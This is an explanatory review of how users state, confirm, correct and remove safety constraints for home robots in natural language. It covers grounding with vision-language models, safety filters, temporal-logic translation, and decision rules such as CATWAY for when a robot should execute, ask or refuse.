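# How people state, confirm, correct and remove robot safety constraints in language

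## What a user tells the robot and what can go wrong

A robot that shares a home or workplace with people needs limits on where it goes and how it moves. Engineers build in some of these limits, and people around the robot can state others in ordinary speech. Software turns what they say into a rule that the robot's motion must obey. A limit stated this way is a semantic constraint, which depends on what things are or mean to people and not only on their shape.

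Suppose a mobile home robot carries laundry along a hallway, past a playroom closed off by a baby gate. A toddler often stands behind the gate, and a parent tells the robot, "stay away from the baby gate." Without this instruction, the robot still would not have hit the gate, because its sensors detect a solid object there. But it might have passed within a few centimetres of the bars, where the toddler could reach through, and it would have treated the doorway as free floor when the gate was open. The parent probably wants to prevent both. The instruction doesn't specify how far away the robot must stay, whether the limit applies at night when the playroom is empty, or whether a guest may send the robot in to fetch a toy. A constraint's scope is the set of objects, places, tasks, people and times to which it applies, and the parent has stated very little of it.

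### Limits that no factory can set

A manufacturer can program a robot to avoid walls because a wall is an obstacle in every house. But only the owner of an expensive rug knows that wheels should stay off it, as Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*. Their other examples include a coffee spill, which did not exist when the robot left the factory, and a workout area that matters while somebody is exercising there. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) add a nurse who tells a delivery robot to "be quiet around the patient's bed" while the patient should not be disturbed. The robot cannot tell from the bed's shape whether anyone is asleep in it.

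Most mobile robots sense shape best. They typically rely on simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software that builds a map of obstacles while tracking the robot's own position. SLAM treats a rug or an exercise mat as floor. Santos and colleagues ran a robot with only a SLAM map through two simulated rooms, one with a workout corner and one with a rug the owner wanted kept clean. The robot reached its goal in both rooms but violated the owner's limit each time. Adding a safety layer to the same map did not help, because the layer used only the obstacles that SLAM had found. In a test on a real robot, the SLAM-only version cut through an area closed off with caution tape.

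Two rooms and one taped-off floor are a small sample, but Feng and colleagues found the same result in more scenes. In their simulations of forbidden areas such as rugs and a swimming pool, a robot that enforced only geometric limits obeyed the spoken limit in 25% of runs.

### The parts of the software

The nominal policy is the controller that pursues the task, here moving the laundry down the hallway, before any safety check. It may be a simple route planner or a large neural network, and it may have no information about the gate. A safety filter sits between the nominal policy and the wheels, passing safe commands through and replacing unsafe ones. If the planned route clips the corner by the gate, the filter steers or brakes. It leaves the commands unchanged for the rest of the trip.

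To do this, the filter needs a failure set, the set of robot states that the constraints forbid. A state can include speed as well as position, so a constraint might forbid the robot from being within half a metre of the gate, or from moving faster than a slow walk within two metres of it. The half metre is a margin, the distance the robot keeps from a constrained object or region. Parents do not usually give exact distances, so in most cases the software has to supply the number.

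The robot also has to work out which thing in the house is the baby gate. This is called grounding, which means linking the words of a constraint to objects or regions that the robot perceives. Recent systems often do this with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together as input. Given a camera image and the words "baby gate", the VLM marks a patch of the image, and the robot then uses depth readings to place that patch on its map.

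Santos and colleagues define the failure set that matters as the one in the person's mind, and treat the robot's version as an estimate of it. If that estimate is wrong, a filter can enforce it perfectly while the robot does exactly what the person wanted to forbid.

### Hard constraint or preference

Suppose the parent had said "be careful near the gate". This could mean a forbidden zone around the gate or a speed limit that applies only close to it. Both are hard constraints, which the robot must respect even if the laundry never arrives. The sentence could also express a preference, which the planner weighs against the task. Engineers usually implement a preference as a penalty. Each second near the gate adds to the route's penalty, but the robot still goes past the gate if the detour is long enough.

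Feng and colleagues treat "be extra careful near stairs" as a hard constraint with vague content. A language model turns it into a forbidden zone, a speed limit or a mixture of the two. In the mixed form, the robot breaks the rule only when it is both too close and too fast, so it may move slowly right up to the stairs. That is sensible for stairs but may be wrong for a toddler's fingers, and a parent cannot tell from the words alone which form the robot is using.

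Most earlier work on language and robots either treated safety as a penalty or left it out, according to Feng and colleagues. A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it, and Santos and colleagues' experiments suggest the risk. One of their test robots received the spoken limit but had no filter, only a planner with a high penalty for entering the forbidden area. Its run in the workout room ended in a collision. In the hallway it slowed down, found no other path, and then drove across the rug towards the goal. These failures were partly due to that particular planner, which coped badly with obstacles that appeared during the run, so they don't show the effect of penalties alone.

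Hard constraints can make a task impossible. In *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, Lignos, Raman and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a robot "Don't go to the kitchen" and also "Visit the kitchen". No controller can satisfy both. Their software identifies the two conflicting sentences and leaves out a third, harmless one about the camera. The parent could create the same conflict without noticing, by telling the robot on Monday not to go through the gate and asking on Thursday for clean towels in the playroom. A robot that treated the limit as a preference would go in, while one that treated it as a hard constraint would have to stop and explain. Stopping is better when a child is behind the gate, but irritating when the limit was only meant to prevent scuffed paint.

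### State, confirm, edit, revoke

A user can state, confirm, correct and remove a safety constraint. If a parent states a constraint in words that could mean several things, or nothing the robot can use, the robot may ask a clarifying question ("Do you mean the gate by the playroom or the one upstairs?").

Next, the robot can offer a read-back, which restates the constraint it has inferred in words or pictures. Confirmation is the parent's approval of the read-back, and it can come before the robot starts enforcing the constraint or while it is enforcing it.

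Later the parent says "Give it a bit more room." This is a correction, an utterance that changes an existing constraint or the behaviour it produces. Here it changes only the margin. Finally the parent revokes the constraint, either removing it for good because the child has outgrown the gate or suspending it for a weekend while the child is at a grandparent's house. A suspended constraint has to be restored afterwards, either automatically or by someone who remembers to do it.

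App menus already let users set, correct and remove constraints. Amazon tells owners of its home robot Astro to open the map, select the "out of bounds" tool, and add, edit or delete zones before saving. Spoken commands support fewer of these operations. In Santos and colleagues' system, each new command enlarges the failure set and no step shrinks it, so a user cannot take back a limit once it is stated.

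### Too loose and too wide

A constraint that is too loose permits the harm the user wanted to prevent, for example if the margin is only ten centimetres or the limit lapses when the gate swings open. A constraint can also be so wide that it stops useful work, such as when the robot treats the entire hallway as part of the gate and does not move the laundry.

Santos and colleagues measured whether a constraint was too wide or too loose by dividing the area the robot marked as forbidden by the area that should have been forbidden. A ratio above one means the constraint was too wide, and a ratio below one means it was too loose. For the same workout corner, "avoid the floormat and weights" gave a ratio of 0.83, while the vaguer "exercise station" gave 4.04 and put most of the room off limits. The parent who says "keep away from the baby's stuff" should expect a similarly oversized forbidden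 area.

The ratio can hide a third possibility, that the area is the right size but in the wrong place. If the software grounds "baby gate" to a fireguard across the room, the constraint is too loose at the gate and too wide at the fireplace, and the two errors cancel out in the ratio. Santos and colleagues therefore also measured how much the marked area overlaps the true one. In their rug scene, the ratio stayed close to one but the overlap was fairly low, mainly because their method left out parts of the rug far from the robot.

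A constraint that covers too much area can keep the robot from finishing its task, though it is easy to mistake for caution. Feng and colleagues tested an adapted version of Santos and colleagues' method on forbidden areas, and in 45% of runs the robot ran out of time because it had marked too much of the scene as off limits. With Feng and colleagues' own method, which traces object outlines more closely, this happened in 5% of runs. A stuck robot harms nobody directly, but an owner whose robot keeps getting stuck has a good reason to delete the constraint.

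Users can notice a stalled robot the same day, but a margin that is too small has no visible effect until the child and the robot are at the gate together. The read-back is therefore the main chance to catch that error earlier, but people often approve a wrong specification when they check one.

### Zones drawn on a map

Owners of robot vacuums have set limits for years, mostly by drawing them. iRobot added Keep Out Zones to some Roomba and Braava models in October 2019, as Engadget's *Roomba update tells your robovacs to steer clear of trouble spots* (2019) reported, and The Ambient's *The iRobot app finally catches up to rivals* noted that Roborock and Neato already had the feature. The method is nearly the same across makers. In iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?* the owner places rectangles on the robot's map, and they apply whether cleaning starts from the phone, a voice assistant or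 the button on the robot. The app also recommends zones where the robot has got stuck several times, for the owner to approve. In Samsung's *How can I set a No-go zone on my Jet Bot?* owners drag and resize a red box. Samsung also describes a boundary strip that the owner can instead lay on the floor, 15 cm from the spot to avoid.

Manufacturers disagree about whether owners should use zones for safety. Neato Robotics suggests them for a child's play area or fragile items, and Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* recommends a virtual wall to keep the vacuum away from dangerous places like stairs. But the manual for Roborock's S4 Max warns owners to use zones only to customise the cleaning area and never to isolate hazards. The same page warns that moving the robot by hand or changing the home significantly may erase the zones, which may be why.

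These products also accept spoken restrictions, though less precise ones. Ecovacs' *OK, YIKO* recommends spoken commands for its Deebot vacuums, including "Don't vacuum here" and "Do not clean here for now". Neither command specifies how large an area "here" covers, and "for now" has no end date. More general home robots are starting to offer similar controls. 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid with US deliveries starting in 2026, has a speech interface that the company says gives access to all features, and The Jerusalem Post reports that its owners can define no-go zones.

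A user who draws a box on the robot's map matches the object to a place by eye and chooses the margin, whereas a spoken constraint leaves the software to work out the boundary. The user can also check the drawn box on the screen. But the box stays fixed on the map, so if a parent moves the baby gate from the hallway to the kitchen doorway, the robot will keep avoiding an empty stretch of hallway. A spoken constraint on "the baby gate" can follow the gate if the software recognises it in the new place, but the user can't see the boundary unless the robot shows it.

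### Structured English

Researchers were turning sentences into robot rules well before VLMs. *LTLMoP* (Finucane, Jing and Kress-Gazit, 2010) presented a toolkit that translated structured English, a small fixed grammar, into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or eventually happen. The toolkit then used the logic to generate a controller guaranteed to satisfy the sentences, as long as the world behaved as the user had assumed. An article in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* (2011) says the toolkit's features include a tool for drawing the regions of a workspace and support for phrases such as "between" and "within x". So the user still did the grounding by hand, and the sentences referred to regions that already had names.

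Structured English avoided ambiguity, but Lignos and colleagues observe that its users still had to understand much of the underlying logic. Their own system accepted free English and translated "Don't go to the hallway" as a rule that the robot must always be outside the hallway. Simply negating the formula for "Go to the hallway", which means visiting at least once, would not have produced a ban.

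Fourteen people tested the system by directing a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue game. The software understood 94.1% of the 559 commands analysed, but this figure was based on the software's own responses, so a command that it accepted and misread would have counted as a success. All fourteen participants finished the game, which suggests that serious misreadings were rare, but the game depended on sending the robot to rooms and having it defuse bombs. Users can see when a robot has misread "go to the lab" because it goes to the wrong room, but they get no such sign when it has misread "stay away".

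Researchers are still working on translating English into temporal logic, as in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), but grounding, the linking of words to physical objects and places, has changed more since LTLMoP. When a user speaks a limit, the systems built by Santos and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues find the rug or the desk in the camera image and work out the forbidden area from there, so no one has to draw regions by hand.

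## From a sentence to an enforced limit on motion

In 2024, Santos and colleagues built a system that turns a spoken limit into an enforced one while the robot is driving. A year later, Feng and colleagues extended the idea to margins and speed limits, and their system fixes several weaknesses of the first. Somil Bansal is an author of both papers.

### Boxes around the named object

Santos and colleagues use OWLv2, a VLM that finds objects in an image from a written description. At each update, OWLv2 receives the current camera image and every command the user has given so far, and draws a box around whatever matches the words. The software uses depth readings to project the pixels inside the box onto the floor. It ignores pixels beyond a set distance, because a box around a distant object can include a lot of empty floor.

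The software then adds the projected region to the failure set by set union:

new failure set = old failure set ∪ projected region

The new set contains everything in the old one, so the system cannot drop a limit. The software also ignores most of the sentence. It uses only the box, so a user cannot ask for a margin, and "slow down on the rug" would put the rug off limits just as "avoid the rug" does.

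A box outlines an object only crudely. When a gate is seen at an angle, its box also covers floor in front of it and behind it, and Santos and colleagues suggest that later systems trace the object's outline instead. Vague wording can add to the problem, as it did when "exercise station" produced a forbidden area four times too large. In the rug scene, though, the researchers tried "carpet", "expensive rug", "rug" and "rug in the hallway", and the size of the area changed little. This may be because a rug is a single object with a visible edge, while a "station" is a loose group of things. Two rooms are too few to say how much vague wording affects the area in general, but they suggest that a robot should encourage users to name objects, such as "the baby gate" rather than "the baby's corner".

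### Why a late command can fail

A moving robot cannot stop or turn instantly, so the filter has to act before the robot reaches the forbidden area. Santos and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate how early. The method starts from the failure set and finds the larger set of states from which the robot will end up in the failure set whatever it does. A robot driving quickly towards the gate may already be in this larger set while still some distance away.

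The calculation treats the robot's motion as a game between two players. One steers the robot away from the failure set, and the other pushes it towards the set with a disturbance of limited strength, such as a slipping wheel. The solution assigns a number to each combination of position and heading. A negative number means the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. While the number is positive, the filter passes the nominal policy's commands. Otherwise, it substitutes the command that moves the robot towards safety fastest. In practice, the researchers make the filter step in slightly before the number reaches zero, to allow for delays.

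Every new constraint changes the solution, and solving the game from scratch takes too long for a robot that is already moving. The software instead starts from its previous solution, which works faster because a newly forbidden rug mostly affects states near the rug. In the workout room, this update took 3 seconds. The robot kept using the old filter until the update finished, and at the simulated robot's top speed of 1 m/s, it could travel 3 metres in that time.

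The researchers gave the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" at 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. At 9 seconds, a robot with a planner but no filter slowed down but could not turn fast enough to stay out of the area, while the robot with the filter avoided it. At 12 seconds, the update came too late for even the robot with the filter, which entered the area and then took the quickest way out.

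A parent is likely to give the command late, after seeing the robot approach the gate. A designer could make the robot stop when it hears a new limit and wait until the update is complete, and a three-second delay seems acceptable. The simulated robot could not do this because it had a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, but the real one could stand still.

The filter also made trips take longer. On the real robot, the trip around the caution tape took 26 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the robot that drove through the taped-off area. The filter overrode the planner for 29% of that 26-second trip, and for 62% of the simulated trip past the rug.

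### A written record for each constraint

Feng and colleagues add a step between the sentence and the camera image. A language model, GPT-4o, converts each instruction into a short record with five fields. For the baby gate, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | spatial exclusion |
| Object | baby gate |
| Buffer (the margin) | 0.5 m |
| Maximum speed | none |
| Maximum turning speed | none |

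The type field reflects three classes of constraint. Spatial exclusion keeps the robot out of an area, away from an object, or out from under one. Kinematic modulation limits the robot's speed, either everywhere or near something. Abstract intent covers vague requests such as "be quiet around the bed", which the language model must translate into the other two classes.

The robot keeps the records in a list of active constraints, which has a maximum length. Feng and colleagues do not specify what happens when a user states a new constraint and the list is full. The user would see if the robot refused the new constraint, but might not notice if it deleted the oldest one, which could be the constraint about the baby gate.

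The researchers gave GPT-4o 12 instructions, five times each. It produced a correct record in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so it never made a wrong record without asking. This is encouraging, and current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o. But the researchers chose the instructions and decided which records were correct. An instruction like "stay away from chairs" has no single correct margin, so a record the researchers accepted could still differ from what a particular user meant.

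To find the object, the system combines two image models. One recognises objects from words but gives them blurred edges, while the other traces sharp edges without identifying the objects. The system keeps the sharp-edged regions that overlap enough with the blurred ones. It then uses depth readings to build a 3D model of each constrained object and flattens that model onto the floor map. The 3D model persists when the camera turns away, so the robot can still avoid a gate that is out of view. However, the system assumes that nothing in the environment moves, which is not true of a baby gate that opens several times a day.

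### How the filter scores a movement

For a forbidden zone, the filter computes a score by subtracting the margin from the robot's distance to the object. With a margin of 0.5 m, a robot 0.7 m from the gate scores 0.2 and a robot 0.4 m away scores −0.1. A robot with a score of zero or below is in the failure set. For a speed limit, the score is the permitted speed minus the actual speed. For a mixed limit, such as the one for stairs, the filter takes the larger of the distance score and the speed score, so the result is negative only when both scores are negative. The overall score is the lowest among all active constraints and ordinary obstacles.

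The filter then looks a short way ahead. It searches for the sequence of commands whose worst moment is the least bad:

safety score = max over command sequences (min over time steps of the overall score)

The filter can't check every command sequence, so it samples 50, simulates where each would take the robot, and refines the search around the best one. If the nominal policy's plan keeps the score above 0.25 m, the robot's radius, the filter lets the policy's command through. Otherwise it sends the first command of the safest sequence it has found.

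Feng and colleagues also tested a filter that chooses from 25 commands the safe one closest to the nominal command. It takes 10 milliseconds on average instead of 2, but it slows the robot more smoothly near a bed or sofa.

This design avoids the three-second recomputation because the filter calculates everything afresh at each step, but it lacks the formal guarantee of Santos and colleagues' method, which can prove that the robot will stay out of the failure set if the failure set and the model of the robot are right. A filter that samples and looks only a few steps ahead might miss a danger or an escape route. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a formal guarantee but argue that it matters little for a robot that can brake to a stop within a few steps, which seems reasonable for a slow machine on wheels.

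### Results in simulation and in an office

In simulated homes and gardens, Feng and colleagues' robot respected the spoken limit in at least 93% of runs for every type of instruction. It did not always reach its goal as well:

| Type of instruction | Limit respected | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 100% | 92% |
| Move slowly near an object | 93% | 90% |
| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% |
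| Two limits at once | 93% | 73% |
| Vague intent | 100% | 60% |

The vague instructions were "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees". The robot never broke the limit in these runs, but it ran out of time in four of the ten. In two of those four, it had marked too large an area, and in the other two, the filter kept overriding a route that would have worked. Ten runs is a small sample, and the simulator gave the robot its exact position.

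In a hardware test, the researchers told a small wheeled robot in a cluttered office, "Don't go under the standing desk." With a version of the system that avoided only physical obstacles, the robot tried to take a shortcut under the desk. The adapted version of Santos and colleagues' method marked too much floor as forbidden, and the robot never reached its goal. With the full system, the robot went around the desk and reached its goal, even though reflective monitors disturbed its depth readings and its position estimate drifted.

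### The margin that nobody stated

Suppose the hallway is 1.2 m wide, the gate is in one wall, and the robot is 0.5 m wide. The parent has said only "stay away from the baby gate", and the language model fills in how far away the robot must stay.

| Margin | Width left for the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.7 m | Passes with 0.2 m to spare |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Fits exactly, with no room for error |
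| 0.8 m | 0.4 m | Cannot pass |

Both 0.5 m and 0.8 m are sensible readings of "stay away". At 0.5 m, the robot delivers the laundry, but the toddler may still be able to touch the robot. At 0.8 m, the robot cannot use the hallway at all. The outcome depends on a number the user never gave. Some of Feng and colleagues' test instructions state the distance, such as "maintain 0.25 m margin from cars", while others, such as "stay away from chairs", leave the language model to choose it.

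Even a stated distance can be ambiguous, because the software might measure from the robot's edge or from its centre. The table above measures from the edge, and so in effect does Feng and colleagues' filter, since its 0.25 m threshold adds the robot's radius to the margin. With a margin of 0.5 m, the robot's centre has to stay at least 0.75 m from the gate and 0.25 m from the opposite wall, which leaves it a strip 0.2 m wide. If the software measured from the centre and left out the radius, a margin of 0.8 m would let the robot through, with its edge only 0.55 m from the gate. A robot that measured the same margin from its edge would stop, although both robots could announce "I will stay 0.8 metres away".

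Perception errors use up the same space. With a margin of 0.5 m, the robot has 0.2 m to spare, so if the software draws the gate 0.2 m further into the hallway than it is, the robot can't get through. A loose box around the gate could easily cause this error. The parent would see a stalled robot and couldn't tell whether the margin or the outline had stopped it.

### Translating the sentence into temporal logic

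Some limits concern order and timing more than distance, such as "don't go into the playroom until I've closed the stair gate". Researchers still express these limits in linear temporal logic, but now use language models to translate them. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a module that does this for robots that use a language model as their planner.

The module first finds the phrases that refer to objects, places and conditions and matches them to a fixed vocabulary. It translates the rest of the sentence into a formula with placeholders for those phrases, then replaces the placeholders with the matching vocabulary terms. It converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks what has happened so far. Before each action, the module checks whether the action would make the rules impossible to satisfy. If so, it blocks the action and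 explains why to the planner, which tries again.

The formulas consist of statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot is in the hallway", and contain no margins. Before a formula can forbid a robot from being "near" the gate, somebody has to define what distance counts as near.

Yang and colleagues tested the module on simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints concerned the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also involved handling objects.

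| Method | Safe runs: rooms | Safe runs: objects |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints written into the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Module, translations unchecked | 84% | 94% |
| Module, translations checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

Enforcement never failed once the formulas were right, so the unsafe runs came from mistranslation. Mistranslation also lowered task completion. The robot completed 76% of the room tasks and 88% of the object tasks with unchecked formulas, and 98% of both after experts checked them.

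The perfect score depends on someone who can read temporal logic, and Yang and colleagues include this expert check in their design. A parent could not do the check. In one of the paper's examples, "you can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula that mentions the hallway thirteen times.

Language models translate instructions into temporal logic better now than in 2023. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the right formula for 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of instructions on three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scored within three points of it on each. The 97.2% was for commands to a mine rover, where about one in 36 still came out wrong. The paper also presents a much smaller translator that scored 95.4% on the rover commands and ran in a little over a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.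 This translator selects from fixed options, so every formula it produces is grammatically valid, and its design includes no questions to the user.

A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that language models usually get the grammar of formal specifications right and make errors in meaning much more often than errors in grammar. This is a problem for a safety constraint because the software will enforce a wrong formula exactly as written, without reporting an error.

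Software can catch some of these errors before a person sees them. The system in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates each formula back into English and compares it with the original instruction. It also translates the instruction into a formula five times to check whether the results agree. The system withholds the formula if the combined evidence is too weak. Agreement alone was poor evidence. When GPT-5.2 translated instructions into a logic with time limits, 37.5% of the translations that came out the same each time were wrong.

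Wang and colleagues can cap the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula. With the cap at 10%, the system accepted formulas for about 35% of the instructions for this logic. If errors reached the cap, more than a quarter of the accepted formulas would be wrong. The benchmark also contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting "correct" formulas. No automatic check can find the intended meaning of these instructions, because the sentence alone does not determine it.

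A home robot probably needs both maps and logic. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a design for an outdoor robot that stores lasting rules about places in a map and handles time-dependent rules with temporal logic. In this design, "stay away from the baby gate" would go into the map and "until she's asleep" would go into the logic.

### Filters that take the sentence directly

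A robot can violate a safety limit even when the limit is in its task instructions. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told a robot arm running π0.5, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements, not to hit or grasp any object. It tried to grasp a bowl anyway and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

One approach is to train a separate filter, a single neural network that takes in the camera images, the arm's position and the user's sentence, and estimates how safe a proposed movement is under that sentence. If the estimate is too low, the filter substitutes another movement. It does this without first converting the sentence into a record, outline or forbidden zone. In principle, it could enforce limits that are hard to draw on a map, such as not tipping over a full glass.

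So far the filter is not reliable enough for a home. In a simulated task, the arm had to move a block without touching objects that the sentence named. It hit one of them in 76% of runs without the filter and 46% with it, but it finished the task in 100% of runs without the filter and only 40% with it. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the arm wiped about 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

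The filter responds to the words. When the researchers steered the arm straight at an object in the block-moving task, it touched the object 74% of the time if the sentence had not mentioned it and 26% of the time if the sentence had named it as off limits. The arm touched off-limits objects 52% of the time when they were not in the training data. A family's particular baby gate would not be in the training data either.

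In another test, the instruction was to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the scene held only cylinders of the named colours. The filter guided the arm to the right colours in the right order in 64% of runs. This may be what the user wanted, but the user got no warning that the cube was missing. A system with a separate step for finding the object could at least report that it found no match.

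A VLM could supervise such a filter by watching the robot and raising an alarm. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but raised a false alarm on nearly two thirds of the safe images.

### Where a person can inspect the result

In Feng and colleagues' system, the constraint takes several forms between the user's sentence and the control of the wheels. The robot could show the user any of these forms, and each reveals different errors.

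| What the robot shows | What the user could notice | What the user could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The record in words | Wrong object name, wrong margin, a ban where the user wanted a speed limit | The robot has matched the words to the wrong gate |
| A camera image with the object outlined | Wrong object, outline too large or too small | The margin and any speed limit |
| A floor map with the forbidden area shaded | Area in the wrong place, blocked hallway | Speed limits, and limits that apply only at certain times |
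| The planned route | Whether the robot can still do its job | What the robot will do on other trips |

Santos and colleagues' system has no record to show the user, but it could display the box and the map. Tabbara and colleagues' filter has no box or map to display. It compresses the images and the sentence into a list of 2,048 numbers that nobody can interpret, so a user can check the constraint only by watching the robot move.

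For temporal logic, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a dialogue that replaces the expert. The robot first lists the objects it thinks the user means and then describes each step of the task in English. Fixed rules produce these sentences from the formula, which avoids the risk of a language model's paraphrase sounding right when the formula is wrong. The user can approve the result or type a correction, which a language model uses to write a new formula.

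Inspecting the constraints matters even more when the robot adds some that nobody requested. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a VLM generates its own list of safe and unsafe regions from images of the scene, using short terms such as NEAR(desk) and ON(floor). A user who has not stated a limit has no reason to expect one, and would need to see the list to understand why the robot won't approach the desk.

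A read-back can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. "I will stay 0.8 metres from the baby gate" matches the stored limit, but the parent would have to know the widths of the hallway and the robot to realise that the robot can't deliver the laundry. The robot already has both measurements. It could run its route planner with the new limit before enforcing it, and tell the parent, "If I stay that far away, I can't get down the hallway."

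## Deciding when the robot should ask

Whether a robot should ask about a constraint depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be, weighed against the disruption of interrupting someone. A busy parent would soon tire of approving every constraint, but a robot that never asked would sometimes enforce the wrong limit without anyone noticing. Most research on this choice concerns instructions to do something, such as putting a cup in a bin, so a designer has to adapt it before using it for safety constraints.

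### Asking when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for robots that plan with a language model. The model gives each candidate action a probability, and KnowNo keeps every action above a cut-off. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

The designers set the cut-off with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They collect example situations in which they know the correct action, and record how much probability the model gave that action in each one. If they want the kept actions to include the correct one in 85% of new situations, they choose a cut-off that the correct action's probability met in about 85% of the examples. The method guarantees this rate only while new situations resemble the examples.

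KnowNo assumes that the robot can perform whichever action it picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their software samples ten possible movements for a robot arm and predicts the outcome of each. A VLM describes the outcomes in words, then rates them along with an extra option, "none of the above". The arm acts if one outcome remains and asks if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction.

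Researchers gave a robot arm ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", with one bin for clean cups and one for dirty ones. Letting the robot ask questions raised the success rate by 15% over an earlier method that always trusted the VLM's choice, though there were only 20 ambiguous trials per task. In the cup task, people had to steer the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. The researchers counted each question as a single step, so answering questions adds very little to the 6%.

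It also matters for constraints whether the robot doesn't know what the user wants or knows but can't do it. If a 0.8 m margin blocks the hallway and stops the robot from delivering the laundry, asking "Which gate do you mean?" won't solve the problem.

Neither system's cut-off accounts for how bad a mistake would be. A robot would need the same confidence to put a cup in a bin as to drive into a playroom with a toddler in it. *Act or Clarify?*, a 2026 paper on human communication, proposes that people ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything. A robot can follow a similar rule if someone tells it how bad each mistake would be.

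### CATWAY's costs and decision rule

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, puts a price on each kind of mistake. CATWAY is a piece of software that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It distinguishes four conditions:

- A clear instruction is possible and permitted, and has one acceptable reading.
- An ambiguous instruction has several acceptable readings that lead to different actions.
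- An infeasible instruction needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks.
- An unsafe instruction breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority to give it.

A loss matrix is a table that shows how bad each action is under each condition. Asking an unnecessary question about a clear instruction counts as a loss of one unit.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
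|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then obey. The extra unit corresponds to the robot carrying out an unsafe instruction that the person has confirmed one time in twenty.

The robot never knows for certain which condition holds, so CATWAY estimates a probability for each one. For each action, it multiplies the loss under each condition by that condition's probability and adds the results to get the action's expected loss. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss, or asks a question if several actions tie for the lowest.

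Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, with probability 1 − p. The expected losses of executing and asking are:

execute: 20(1 − p)

ask: p + 2(1 − p)

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when 18(1 − p) is less than p, that is, when p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has an expected loss of 4p, which is lower than that of asking when p is below 2/5. The robot therefore asks when p is between 40% and about 95%. The threshold for executing falls to 5/6 if the alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", and to 2/3 if it is "infeasible".

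Suppose a parent tells the robot to take the laundry to the playroom. The software estimates an 80% chance that the instruction is clear, a 15% chance that it is ambiguous because there are two baskets, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe because the toddler is playing there. For "take the laundry to the bedroom", the estimates are 97%, 2% and 1%.

| Action | Expected loss: playroom | Expected loss: bedroom |
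|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.75 | 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30 |
| Ask | 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.90 | 0.97 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.99 |
| Refuse | 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.65 | 0.97 × 4 + 0.02 × 3 = 3.94 |

The robot goes to the bedroom without asking, but it asks about the playroom because of the 5% chance of danger. If the software counted that 5% as clear, executing would have a loss of 0.75 and asking a loss of 0.85, so the robot would enter the playroom without asking.

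### Where the probabilities come from

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to identify which condition applies, and once to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines the answers and ratings into four probabilities.

The model usually gives the same answer all ten times, but ten votes for "clear" do not prove that an instruction is clear, so the software has to reserve some probability for the other conditions. A common method adds a small number of imaginary votes, v, to each condition. After ten real votes for "clear", that condition has 10 + v votes and each of the others has v. With Derner's costs, the robot executes the instruction only if 10 + v is greater than 25v, which requires v to be below 5/12, or about 0.417.

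For one model, Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, the fitted value was 0.447. A robot using only this model's votes would therefore have asked about every clear instruction. The next lower value that Derner considered, 0.398, would have let it execute all those with unanimous votes and cut its mean loss in unfamiliar settings from 0.271 to 0.039. Adding the ratings removes this all-or-nothing behaviour.

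### What CATWAY achieved

Derner tested CATWAY with three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The tests used 441 new household instructions and 181 instructions for two other robots, one in a production cell and one making indoor deliveries. Throughout the tests, CATWAY kept the settings it had learned from household instructions.

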